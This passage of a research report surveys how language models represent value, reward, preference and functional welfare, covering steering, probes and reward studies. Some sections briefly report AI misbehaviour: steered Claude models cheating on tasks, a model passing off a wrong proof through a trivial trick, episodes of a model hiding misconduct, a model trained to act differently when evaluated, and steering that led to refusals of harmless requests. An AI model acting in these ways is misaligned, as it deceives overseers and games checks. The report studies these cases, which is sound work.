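A language model can also learn from rewards that appear in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The recurrent network that Wang and Kurth-Nelson studied learned from rewards with fixed weights after it had been trained on many reward tasks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 70B, a model trained to predict text, does something similar.

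In the first task, Llama chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. The prompt included Llama's earlier choices and rewards. Over 30 rounds, Llama often learned the best sequence, although an 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance. A Q-learning model described Llama's choices better than a model that used only the immediate reward.

Llama's hidden state has 8,192 numbers, and each may mix several concepts. To separate them, Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds the hidden state from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that correlated with the TD errors of the Q-learning model. The best match had a correlation of 0.58, and its activation jumped when the experimenters unexpectedly changed the rewards or where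 each choice led.

Setting this one feature to zero made Llama worse at the task and made its choices less like a Q-learner's. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation had no such effect on the similarity to Q-learning. This is a fairly weak control, because a feature could have a low correlation just by being inactive most of the time.

In a second task, Llama was given records of Q-learning agents moving around a 5 × 5 grid and had to predict their next moves. Its predictions were better when the prompt showed the real rewards than when it showed random ones. Four features had correlations of at least 0.75 with the agents' TD errors, and zeroing these features made Llama's predictions much worse. The errors belonged to the agents Llama was predicting, so a model can represent a prediction error without having a stake in the reward.

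The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of places visited on a random walk through three clusters of connected places, and had to predict the next one. TD learning can still apply if it predicts how often each place will appear from now on, with later visits counting for less. The TD error then measures surprise about observations, not whether events are good or bad.

The TD error also differs from the improbability of the next place. Suppose a place has four neighbours, three in its own cluster and one in the next. Each step has a probability of one in four and a surprisal of 2 bits, but only the step into the next cluster greatly changes which places are likely to follow. The best feature correlated at 0.60 with the TD error, while no feature correlated above 0.18 with the improbability of the next place. When Demircan and colleagues zeroed the feature that best matched the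 TD error, Llama's prediction accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%.

This is the more direct evidence for prediction errors in a language model, because the errors come from the learning process that best described its behaviour, and removing the matching features impaired that behaviour. But a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers picked the highest correlation from many features. They also tested only one model and trained new autoencoders for each task, so they can't say whether Llama uses one general error signal or several specific ones.

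### A value axis built from guessing games

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, started with feedback in a conversation instead of maths scores. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 300 games in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as containing a dash. The player receives +1 or −1 after each attempt and eventually discovers the rule.

The researchers ran these conversations through Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They took the first paragraph after the discovery and compared the model's activity before and after the word or mark that met the criterion. For example, if the player writes "The weather's nice today – I went to the beach", success becomes likely at the dash. They call the direction of the average difference in activity the value axis. The further the model's activity lies along this axis, the more likely the current attempt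 should be to succeed.

On 25 new criteria, the axis distinguished text before the key point from text after it with an AUC above 0.95. But text after the key point is also later in the paragraph, so this test can't rule out that the axis partly tracks position, and tests on other tasks are more informative.

Jiang and colleagues had the model attempt 455 problems from AIME, a maths competition, and then asked whether its answer was correct. Activity along the axis was higher for "yes" than for "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, activity was higher for "no", so the axis doesn't simply respond to agreement. Activity just before the reply also predicted whether the model would express confidence. In attempts where the model backtracked, with phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck", activity was lower on average and dropped sharply just before the backtracking. Signed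 surprise about reward could explain the drop, but the lower average over long stretches of text fits value better.

The results for computer code are less clear. Activity was usually higher for correct solutions than for altered ones. But replacing variable names with single letters, which doesn't stop the code from working, lowered activity more than introducing real bugs did. If the axis measured only the chance of success, the bugs should have lowered it more. The axis may also respond to how clear or familiar the code looks.

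Training the model on answers to GSM8K problems or science questions raised activity along the axis for new answers from the same set, but not for a different set of maths problems. The model may have become more confident in the area it was trained on, or the style of the answers may have become more familiar and so less surprising. Comparing the axis with token probabilities on the same text would help distinguish these explanations.

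In ordinary chatbot prompts, activity along the axis was highest for tightly specified requests, such as extracting a figure from a document, and low for politically sensitive questions such as "is Taiwan China?". The base model did not show these trends. A separate model, trained to recognise evaluations and respond differently to them, had higher activity when the prompt implied that it was being evaluated. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or that evaluations may have clearer criteria for success.

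### Staying on course or turning back

If activity along the axis represents value, changing it should affect whether the model continues with its current approach. For example, if starting over would succeed half the time, the model should continue when it estimates a 70% chance of success with its current approach and start over when it estimates 30%.

When Jiang and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward higher activity along the axis, it more often wrote that its partial solution would reach the right answer, and it backtracked less. Lowering the activity had the opposite effect. In coding tasks, the model wrote shorter programs with fewer comments when activity was high, and longer ones with rambling explanations when it was low. Other researchers have reported similar effects for a "functional welfare axis", which they found through reinforcement learning.

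Later work supports the link between confidence and backtracking in larger models. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) covers three models with 32 billion parameters. Each time a model proposed an answer, the researchers asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They calculated one direction from the difference in the model's activity between high and low ratings, and a second from the difference between final proposals, after which the model stopped, and earlier ones. The table shows the effects of steering Qwen 3 32B with the best direction of each kind.

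| Direction and sign of steering | Change in the probability of backtracking next | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Towards high confidence | −0.22 | +1.0 |
| Towards low confidence | +0.42 | −3.3 |
| Towards stopping | −0.24 | +0.6 |
| Away from stopping | +0.40 | −0.6 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the stopping direction, which was built for that purpose, but the stopping direction had a much smaller effect on stated confidence. If the confidence direction were only an instruction to stop or continue, the two directions should have had similar effects on both measures. The result makes more sense if the model's confidence helps determine whether it stops.

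Confidence is not the only influence on when the models stop, since stated confidence and stopping were only weakly correlated in normal use. The models also often checked unnecessarily. In about 87% of attempts they proposed only one distinct answer, but they proposed answers about eight times on average. Steering them towards confidence mid-attempt removed about four further proposals, with little loss of accuracy. The signal therefore has the expected effect on behaviour, but it may not be a well-calibrated estimate of the chance of success, because Cheng and colleagues fitted it to the models' stated confidence, not to measured success rates.

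### Confidence in an answer is not preference for an option

To separate value from preference, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to prefer one word each. They used direct preference optimization, which makes a chosen answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. Each copy learned to always pick its preferred word from lists such as "dolphin / broccoli / bolt cutter / accordion".

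Preference training raised the models' rate of choosing the favoured word on new lists from 27% to 88%. The researchers then placed each word in the model's reply and measured activity along the value axis. The favoured word ranked highest 36.2% of the time, compared with a near-chance 21% before training. Training therefore affected the axis, but if the axis represented preference, its ranking should have matched the models' choices much more often.

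Activity also rose when the favoured word appeared in ordinary sentences instead of lists, and models that had to use it in variable names wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer code when they had to use it. A model seems to become more confident in whatever it is doing after it gives the kind of answer that training reinforced, even if the task is unrelated to the word.

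The effect of training also depended on where the favoured word appeared. In a subset of ten models, the rate at which it ranked highest rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when it appeared in the model's own reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it appeared in the user's list.

Steering gave the clearest result. Jiang and colleagues changed the original model's activity along the value axis at one option in the user's list. Increasing the activity did not make the model choose that option more often. It chose the option about 38% of the time without steering, and less often with strong steering in either direction. This counts against reading the axis as preference. It also counts against reading it as a Q-value, a separate value for each option, because raising an option's Q-value should make an agent more likely to choose it. The results fit an estimate of V(s), the prospects of the model's current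 attempt, because an option the model has not yet chosen has no V(s).

A different direction did affect the choice. The researchers built it from the same games by comparing the paragraph in which the player first met the criterion with the next one, which the player wrote after receiving its first +1 for the rule. They call this the "boundary" axis and suggest that it represents how good something is, meaning how likely it is to win the user's approval. Preference training raised the favoured word's ranking on this axis both in the user's list and in the model's reply. Increasing activity along the axis at one option in the list raised how often the model chose that option from 37.7% to 44.1%. This increase is modest but consistent with the axis representing a preference.

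## Do language models represent preferences separately from success?

Jiang and colleagues built the value axis and the boundary axis from guessing games, then tested whether these axes affected a model's choices. Another approach is to measure the choices first and then look for activity that predicts them.

### A utility for every task

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, took this approach with Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They showed each model two tasks at a time and let it choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, maths problems and harmful requests. They calculated a utility for each task from these choices, so that the model is more likely to choose whichever of two tasks has the higher utility. As with a reward model's scores, only the differences between utilities matter, so this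 method doesn't set a zero point.

They then showed the model one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from the hidden state at the end of the request. Because each task appeared alone, the hidden state could not be recording which of two tasks the model had just picked. On new tasks, the probe's predictions for Gemma correlated at about 0.87 with the measured utilities, which accounts for roughly 75% of the variation. For Qwen, the correlation was 0.94.

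A probe could predict many of a model's choices just by recognising topics, for example if the model likes maths and dislikes spam. To test this, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out. The correlations fell only to 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. The researchers also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that summarises a text's content as a list of numbers. This text-only baseline was less accurate than the probes on the models' own activity, and the gap widened for topics left out of training.

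### The same task under an evil persona

The probe should also respond when the model's preference changes but the task does not. When the researchers added "you adore cheese" to the prompt, the probe gave higher scores to tasks involving cheese. Across many such prompts, changes in the probe's scores correlated strongly with changes in the model's choices of the tasks concerned (r ≈ 0.95). The correlation was nearly as strong (r = 0.86) when the subject appeared in an unrelated type of task, such as a maths problem about cheese.

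A bigger change is to give the model a different *persona*, the character whose words it produces. A chatbot is a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt can give it an evil persona instead. Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic. They followed each request with an answer that fulfilled it, and measured the probe's score during the answer. The table shows the average score for the harmful versions minus the average for the harmless ones.

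| Probe reads from | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B's activity | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe on Gemma's activity rated the harmless version higher under the default persona and the harmful version higher under the evil one. The text encoder's difference between the two versions also shrank by about two-thirds under the evil persona, so the wording of the conversation probably explains part of the shift, but the difference didn't change sign. The encoder's scores for true and false statements did reverse when a prompt included the instruction "you must lie". A control prompt that gave Gemma a different persona, Aura, did not reverse the probe's scores.

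The probe's predictions correlated positively with the evil persona's choices (0.24), even though that persona's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15). A probe that predicted only what the assistant would like should have correlated negatively with those choices. The positive correlation is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation, but it suggests that the two personas partly share a way of representing what they favour.

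### Steering a choice from 1% to 99%

To test whether Gemma uses this information, Gilg and colleagues added the direction that the probe had learned, which they call the preference vector, to the model's activity at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. The largest change shown was 6% of the typical size of the hidden state. When Gemma made a choice, the probability that it chose a given task was about 99% if they added the vector for that task and subtracted it for the other, and about 1% if they did the reverse. Random directions of the same size had no effect, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. Steering also worked when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

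Pushing only one task had a weaker effect. With two harmless tasks, lowering one was enough to make the model avoid it, but raising one made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that the model already values most ordinary tasks so highly that there is little room to raise them.

The researchers chose the range of strengths after looking at the results, partly to exclude strengths that made the text incoherent, so the figures of 1% and 99% describe steering at its most effective. A more serious limitation is that only one model provides evidence that the preference vector affects choice. The same method produced no comparable effect on Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the probe had predicted that model's choices better.

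The effect was strongest at layer 23 of Gemma, while the probe generalised best at layer 32. The model may have already compared the tasks by layer 32, so changing the information there comes too late. If so, the layer where a quantity is easiest to read may be a poor place to test whether the model uses it.

The vector may represent more than what the prompt has told the model to like, because steering with it could make the model choose a task that went against its persona. But the vector's effects do depend on the persona. In open-ended conversations, the same steering made the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but it didn't make the default assistant measurably evil. This fits a signal that represents what the current character favours.

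Butlin, who supervised the study, has suggested that such representations come more from the way models simulate characters than from reinforcement learning. It is uncertain how far different characters share them. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist instead of prompting it to play one, a probe trained on either the default assistant or the sadist could not predict the other's choices.

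### Why did one direction affect choice and the other not?

A language model seems to represent preference and expected success separately if one direction in its activity controls its choices while another affects only how it carries out a task. But the two experiments that suggest this separation had little in common.

| | Value axis | Preference vector |
|---|---|---|
| Model steered | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
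| Source of the direction | Text before and after an attempt first meets a hidden rule | Choices between pairs of tasks |
| Options | Words in a list | Tasks that the model then carries out |
| Steering | One option raised or lowered | One task raised and the other lowered |
| Effect on choice | None in the expected direction | From about 1% to about 99% |

The choice of model could explain some of the difference, since steering with the preference vector also failed on a Qwen model. But steering with the boundary axis made Qwen3-8B choose the steered option about six percentage points more often, so that model's choices do respond to some directions. The model therefore can't be the only reason the value axis had no effect.

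The data used to fit the direction probably matters too. Gilg and colleagues fitted their vector to choices, so steering with it is more likely to change choices than steering with a direction fitted to success. The steering result is still informative, because a probe can predict choices from information that the model never uses.

A fairer comparison would test both directions in one model, using tasks it likes but usually fails and tasks it dislikes but usually completes. Suppose a model prefers writing proofs to writing advertising copy, but succeeds at 20% of the proofs and 95% of the advertising copy. An estimate of success should be higher for the advertising copy, and a representation of preference higher for the proofs. In ordinary task sets, a model may like what it does well, which would make the two hard to separate.

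### Reward and punishment in a maze of emoji

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) examined what changes inside a language model when training rewards it for something it had no prior preference about. They trained several models to move around mazes made of emoji, choosing one of four directions at each step. They used emoji without obvious emotional associations. Reaching a triangular ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a punishment, and a receipt was neutral.

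After training, they averaged the model's activity over moves that led to each kind of square. The reward vector is the average for rewarded moves minus the average for the other two kinds, and they calculated the punishment vector the same way. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, as they should if reward and punishment are two ends of one scale.

The calculation itself produces some of this opposition. If the three averages had no special relationship and formed an equilateral triangle, subtracting the other two from each would still give the vectors a cosine similarity of −0.5, where −1 means opposite directions and 1 means the same direction. Subtracting only the neutral average is a stricter test, because the same triangle would then give +0.5. Han told a reader who raised this point that the vectors remained opposite under the stricter test. Neutral moves therefore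 lie roughly between rewarded and punished ones, although Han described the arrangement as closer to a triangle than a straight line.

The punishment vector also had effects outside the maze. It made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it resembled the model's directions for negative emotions. Steering with it made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, backtrack excessively and refuse requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

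Han and colleagues used several controls to find out where these effects came from.

| Change | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap which emoji earns the reward and which the punishment | The emoji's own associations cause the effects | Effects remained |
| Use supervised training instead of reinforcement learning | The effects require a reward signal in training | Effects largely remained |
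| Calculate the vectors from a model with no maze training | The maze's appearance is enough to produce the vectors | Little emotional structure |
| Steer a model with no maze training, using vectors from a trained one | Maze training creates the direction | Effects appeared |
| Test models trained only to predict text | Training as an assistant creates the direction | Effects appeared |

The direction therefore seems to exist before maze training, and maze training then links the emoji to it. Han and colleagues say that training "recruits" the direction. The effects also held across different model families, model sizes and reinforcement learning algorithms.

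In the supervised version, the model learns to imitate example answers, without a reward, a punishment or a prediction error. Like reinforcement learning, this teaches it to pursue one kind of square and avoid another. The vectors can't depend on reward as such if they appear without it, so they more likely represent whether a move achieves what the model has learned to do.

A model trained in the maze could register success at reaching the ruler without having a general preference for rulers. When asked whether the trained models saw themselves as seeking the rewarded emoji, Han said the answers to related questions had been unclear. He suspected that the models had no liking for it outside the maze, but he had not studied this rigorously.

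He also didn't know whether the vectors track the total reward of a route, though he expected them to separate high totals from low ones. If two routes end at a ruler but one crosses three card indexes on the way, activity that records only the latest outcome would be equal at the end of both, while a running total would be lower for the route that crosses the card indexes. An estimate of value would differ from both measures because it should depend only on the rewards still to come.

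### Confidence, correctness and how things are going

Han and colleagues interpret the direction as a *functional welfare axis*, a representation of how well or badly the system is doing relative to its goals. This is broader than value, because it could include past success as well as future prospects. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

The axis might instead represent confidence. On maths problems and multiple-choice questions, activity was more positive for correct answers than for incorrect ones, which we would also expect if the axis represented confidence. The researchers therefore grouped the answers by confidence and compared correct and incorrect answers within each group. The difference remained, so they concluded that the axis tracks more than confidence.

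The test depends on the precision of the confidence measure. Suppose a band contains answers with a measured confidence of 80%, but the model's internal estimate is 60% for half of them and 100% for the rest. If the internal estimates are accurate, the correct answers in this band will have an average internal estimate of 85%, and the incorrect ones 60%. Activity that represents the internal estimate would then be higher for correct answers within the band. The result shows that the axis carries information beyond the measured confidence, but that information could be a finer estimate of success.

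That finer estimate would be close to the value of the model's current attempt, and it would explain several of the steering effects. A model that expects to fail has good reason to backtrack and express doubt, and it might refuse a request it doesn't expect to be able to fulfil. The more negative self-descriptions are harder to explain, because an agent can expect to get a sum wrong without describing itself negatively.

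The LessWrong post *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* argues that the axis combines registering whether a task is going well with reacting to that information. Some of the reactions are out of proportion, such as refusing harmless requests after a failure. The post also notes that steering towards reward raises confidence whether or not the answer is correct, so it could make a failing model behave as if it were succeeding. To separate the two parts, the post proposes training a model on documents that encourage resilience to failure, steering it towards punishment, and checking whether it still recognises its own failures but reacts less strongly to them.

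### When "good" and "true" share a direction

The axis could also represent a more general positivity that covers pleasant words and correct answers as well as success. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found evidence for such a direction. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for its stance on 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and identified the direction along which the model's activity varied most. In a layer just past the middle of the network, a statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's support for the statement.

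They then used the same method to find two more directions, one from judgments of whether words were positive or negative, and the other from judgments of simple facts about alphabetical order, such as whether "a" comes before "b". Positions along the original direction correlated at 0.96 with the first and 0.995 with the second. Lu and colleagues concluded that the model represents "good" and "true" along a shared direction, which they call the *valence-assent axis*.

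Two measures can correlate this highly just because both separate the same two groups of items. Suppose half the items score about 0 on both measures and the other half about 10, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The overall correlation will be 0.96 even if the measures are unrelated within each group. The results show that the axis separates good words from bad and true statements from false, but not that it ranks items within those groups in the same way.

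The axis may mainly represent the model's agreement, since each task ended with a judgement such as "support", "positive" or "right". In smaller models, positions along the axis matched the models' own answers better than the correct ones, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the axis reflects internal confidence more than correctness. Asking a model whether its answer was *incorrect*, as Jiang and colleagues did, would help test this, because activity along an agreement axis should be higher for "yes", unlike activity along the value axis.

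Steering along the valence-assent axis affected the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When the researchers steered the model towards agreeing that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and reached the wrong conclusion. When they asked a question about frogs and toads, it stressed either the differences between the animals or their biological relationship, depending on the direction of steering. In all eight models they tested, steering against the truth produced more arguments that were consistent with the answer but based on false claims.

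This could explain some of the effects that Han and colleagues reported. A model pushed towards agreement should accept its own partial solution more readily, backtrack less and sound more confident, without any change in an estimate of success. It is less clear that agreement would separate correct answers from incorrect ones given with the same confidence. Measuring the angle between the two axes in one model would show how much they overlap, and removing the shared part from the welfare axis would show whether the rest still tracks correct answers.

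General positivity explains choices between options less well. When Lu and colleagues steered their model along the valence-assent axis, it became more likely to choose "correct" over "incorrect", but its choice between "apple" and "banana" didn't change. They steered throughout the prompt, which boosted both fruits equally. Gilg and colleagues instead steered each task separately, as a test of preference requires. Applying the valence-assent axis to one fruit at a time would be a fairer comparison.

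The preference vector also partly separates true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues tested their probe on statements that the models reliably knew to be true or false, and for Gemma the average scores of the two groups differed by 1.9 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, that is enough to tell a random true statement from a random false one about 91% of the time. This could reflect a preference for saying true things, which would be unsurprising in an assistant trained to be honest. But the probe was trained only on choices between tasks, so the result could also mean that its direction includes some of the same general positivity.

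### Emotions or situations?

Part of the evidence for the welfare axis is its similarity to directions named after emotions, but those directions may represent something else. Anthropic's researchers identified directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories about people who felt each emotion, and later applied the method to Claude Mythos Preview. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that these directions may track the situation a model is in, such as having few options left. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction built from stories about desperation would also reflect those situations.

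In one episode, Mythos Preview tried to prove something that could not be proved. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose while the model made genuine attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Activity along the "hopeful" and "satisfied" directions then rose as the model presented an incorrect final proof. Peiris thinks this would be odd if the directions represented emotions about achievement, because the model had achieved nothing. On the situational account, the activity changed because the model had gone from having no way forward to having one.

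A third possibility is that the activity represents a value estimate. The estimate can rise for a wrong proof because it is mistaken, just as the CoinRun critic's estimate rose when a background shape looked like a coin. It could even be accurate if the model expected the trick to satisfy whoever checked the proof. Having a way forward is part of what makes a situation valuable, so the situational and value accounts often predict the same activity.

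Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" made it more likely to cheat on tasks, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. Steering it away from "calm" also increased cheating, this time with visible agitation in its writing. Tone and cheating can therefore change separately, which is a reason not to use a model's tone to measure how it judges its prospects.

In Anthropic's tests of preferred tasks, activity along the emotion directions correlated more consistently with arousal (how intense an emotion is) than with pleasantness. Depending on the model, the correlations were 0.35 to 0.43 for arousal and −0.14 to 0.22 for pleasantness, so pleasantness was a poor guide to what these models preferred.

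Peiris proposes measuring the emotion directions during episodes in which the model hid its misconduct. Other tools had already detected features for concealment and avoiding suspicion in those episodes. If the emotion directions were inactive while those features were active, the directions would fail to capture something important about the model's behaviour.

It also matters whose situation the activity concerns. The emotion directions respond to the circumstances of fictional characters and users as well as the model's own. To test whether the welfare axis does too, researchers could have a model successfully write a story about someone who fails. The axis should stay positive if it represents how well the model is doing, and turn negative if it responds to failure in the text.

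### Wellbeing scores and their zero point

Most of these studies compare better with worse but don't identify where good ends and bad begins. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) tries to find that boundary. It measures *functional wellbeing* through a model's choices between experiences, its self-reports and the tone of its replies. The research covered 56 language models and takes no position on whether they are conscious, according to the organisation's newsletter, *AISN #72*.

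Some of the average scores for different kinds of interaction are below.

| Interaction | Wellbeing score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding or debugging | +0.70 |
| Legal or compliance tasks | +0.13 |
| Nonsensical input | −0.04 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User attempting a jailbreak (getting around the model's safety training) | −1.63 |

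As with rewards, comparing experiences only with each other can't determine the zero point in this table. That requires other evidence, such as a comparison with having no interaction. The Center for AI Safety gave models a way to end a conversation and found that they used it to try to end experiences with negative scores.

This makes the zero point more than an arbitrary label, but ending a conversation isn't the same as preferring nothing to a bad experience. Developers train assistants to resist jailbreaks, so a model could end the conversation because that is the correct response. This explanation fits the low score for a user in crisis less well, since a helpful assistant should usually continue. That score may instead reflect the sadness of the topic.

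Small errors in the zero point would also affect some of the conclusions. Raising it by 0.15 would classify legal work as a negative experience, and lowering it by the same amount would classify nonsensical input as a positive one. The study's index of model happiness also depends on the zero point, because it is the share of interactions that are not confidently negative. Larger models generally scored lower than smaller ones from the same family. This could mean that they have worse experiences, or that their zero point is different.

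The agreement between the three measures, which is closer in larger models, is a better argument for an underlying property. The researchers created inputs called *euphorics*, which they optimised only so that the models would choose them. These inputs also made the models' self-reports and tone more positive. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) likewise reports notable agreement between models' stated preferences and their behaviour in a virtual environment.

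However, training affects choices, self-reports and tone together. If it teaches a model to play a cheerful assistant who enjoys creative work and dislikes abuse, all three measures should agree whether or not they have a common cause inside the model. A larger model might simply play the character more consistently. The euphorics have a similar problem. One text euphoric consists of pleasant scenes and words such as "safe, loved, happy", which would very likely make the replies more cheerful. The image euphorics look like noise to people, but models described them as kittens, smiling faces and a laughing baby.

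Measurements inside the models also leave general positivity as a possible explanation. A blog post, *The Poison Is the Medicine*, compared activity in eight open models for pleasant and unpleasant prompts. The resulting direction predicted the study's ranking of interactions without using any data on the models' choices. Interactions may therefore rank in much the same order by how pleasant they sound as by how much the models prefer them. Researchers could separate the two by focusing on interactions where they seem to differ. For example, the Center for AI Safety's scores are negative for playing an AI girlfriend or boyfriend (−0.29), although such conversations are often affectionate, and positive for providing therapy (+0.75), although it often involves distress.

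## Do trained agents act for the sake of reward?

An agent can learn to do what earned reward in training without having reward as its goal. It acts for the sake of reward only if changing its beliefs about what earns reward would change its behaviour. Researchers have studied this by altering the rewards given in training and by altering what a trained model believes about its grader.

### Turner's argument

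In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that trained agents probably won't value reward for its own sake. Reward only sets the size and direction of each change in the weights, so Turner compares it to a chisel that shapes the agent's computations without becoming the agent's goal.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 each time it drops litter into a bin. The training update strengthens whatever activity in the network led to the drop. That activity could be a simple rule, such as "if there is litter ahead, pick it up", or a calculation, such as "dropping litter raises my reward, so I should drop litter". Both lead to the same action and reward, but the calculation requires a concept of reward, which a robot that receives only camera images has little chance to form early in training. The simple rule is therefore likely to come first,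 and once it works well, further updates have little left to change.

Now suppose a button on the wall would set the reward to 100. If the robot never pressed it in training, no update has made pressing it more likely, and the trained robot may roll past it. If the robot once pressed it by accident, the next update would have made pressing it much more likely. On Turner's account, an agent's goals depend on which of its past actions earned reward, not on which available action would earn the most. The CoinRun agent that ignored the moved coin and ran to the end of the level fits this account.

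People may be another example. The blog post *Reward Function Design* points out that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward system would score the drug as good, but people plan with learned value estimates, which score it as bad. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the drug's rewarding effect.

The argument is about what networks are likely to learn, so it allows exceptions, such as an agent that receives its rewards as input or a model that knows enough about its own training to work out what its grader rewards. The same post gives a reason to expect the second exception, which is that a penalty for lying has the same effect in training as a penalty for getting caught lying.

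### Agents that receive rewards as input

Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced *algorithm distillation* in 2022. They recorded the complete learning histories of many reinforcement learning agents, then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict each next action from the observations, actions and rewards before it. The network could then learn new tasks by trial and error without any change to its weights, because it had learned to continue histories in which an agent improves.

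If such a network tries left and gets 0, then tries right and gets 1, it will tend to choose right again. If an experimenter swaps the two numbers, it will tend to choose left. Its behaviour therefore depends on reward in a way that the litter robot's does not. But the network learned only by imitation, so no reward ever updated its weights. If the histories had come from agents that learned to minimise reward, it should have learned to avoid high numbers. The network uses the rewards in its input as information, and its training determines how.

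The recurrent network studied by Wang and Kurth-Nelson is a harder case for Turner, because it was trained with rewards and also received them as input. The best policy in its tasks was to return to whatever had recently produced reward, so training directly favoured computations that respond to reward.

Language models can also respond to rewards in their prompts. *TR-ICRL* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B messages about the reward for its previous attempts at a problem. The model was more accurate when the messages reflected agreement with the majority of its answers than when they were spurious, but even spurious messages gave better results than none. One suggested reason is that the model is usually wrong on a hard question, so a message that it has failed is often true by accident and prompts it to reconsider. The model could use such a message as a hint about the answer without acting for the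 sake of the reward.

### Reward as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) develops the idea that reward is a form of information. The paper is about natural agents, such as people and animals. In the standard theory, reward both provides the signal that updates value estimates and is the quantity the agent tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx argues that nothing in natural agents does both.

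One candidate for human reward is the set of innate signals triggered by things like food, sex and injury. These are simple enough to drive learning. But if they were also the goal, people would value science and love only as a means to more of these signals, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. The other candidate is the satisfaction of goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. These are more plausible as aims, but people have to learn them, and learning already requires a target.

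De Font-Reaulx proposes separating the two jobs by treating reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, called *basic value*, which the agent tries to maximise. In this report's terms, V(s) is a forecast of the long-term total of basic value. Similarly, the brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the light.

In the mathematical version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ of each step. The agent never observes θ, but it receives a signal after each step and uses it to revise its beliefs about θ. An ordinary TD learner doesn't need explicit beliefs. If it keeps its estimates in a table and uses the signal in place of r in the usual update, the estimates converge to the right values as long as the signal equals basic value on average. They converge to the wrong values if the signal is systematically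 misleading, as in de Font-Reaulx's example of an agent for which healthy eating has basic value but sugar produces the signal.

The two accounts differ on what an agent should do when it knows that a signal is false. Suppose a cue has a basic value of 4, and pressing a button adds 10 to the signal without changing anything else. An agent that wants the signal should press the button, but one that treats the signal as evidence should ignore the extra 10, as a person ignores an optical illusion after learning how it works. The second agent can also revise its estimates without a new signal, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

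A plain TD learner can't ignore the extra 10, because its update doesn't use any information about where a signal came from. De Font-Reaulx's proposal therefore describes a more sophisticated agent, and it's not clear how that agent would learn which signals to trust. People can check a judgement of distance by reaching for the object, but there is no similar check for basic value, since de Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in motivation and leaves open whether anything in the world makes an estimate of it accurate.

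### Training on random and wrong rewards

If reward works by strengthening what a network already does, it might change behaviour even when it contains no information about which behaviour is good. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models learning to solve maths problems. They trained the models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same problem, and replaced the usual reward for a correct answer with worse and worse substitutes.

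The table shows how much each reward raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 after 300 training steps. The model started at 49.4%.

| Reward | What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority | The answer that the original model gave most often in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | A common answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
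| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Random rewards eventually produced large gains when the probability of reward was anywhere from 0.001 to 0.7. A probability of zero produced none, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers, and all the answers received the same reward. The ranking of the weaker rewards may not be reliable. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* gives earlier figures of 19.8 points for the gain from format rewards and 15.8 for the gain from random rewards.

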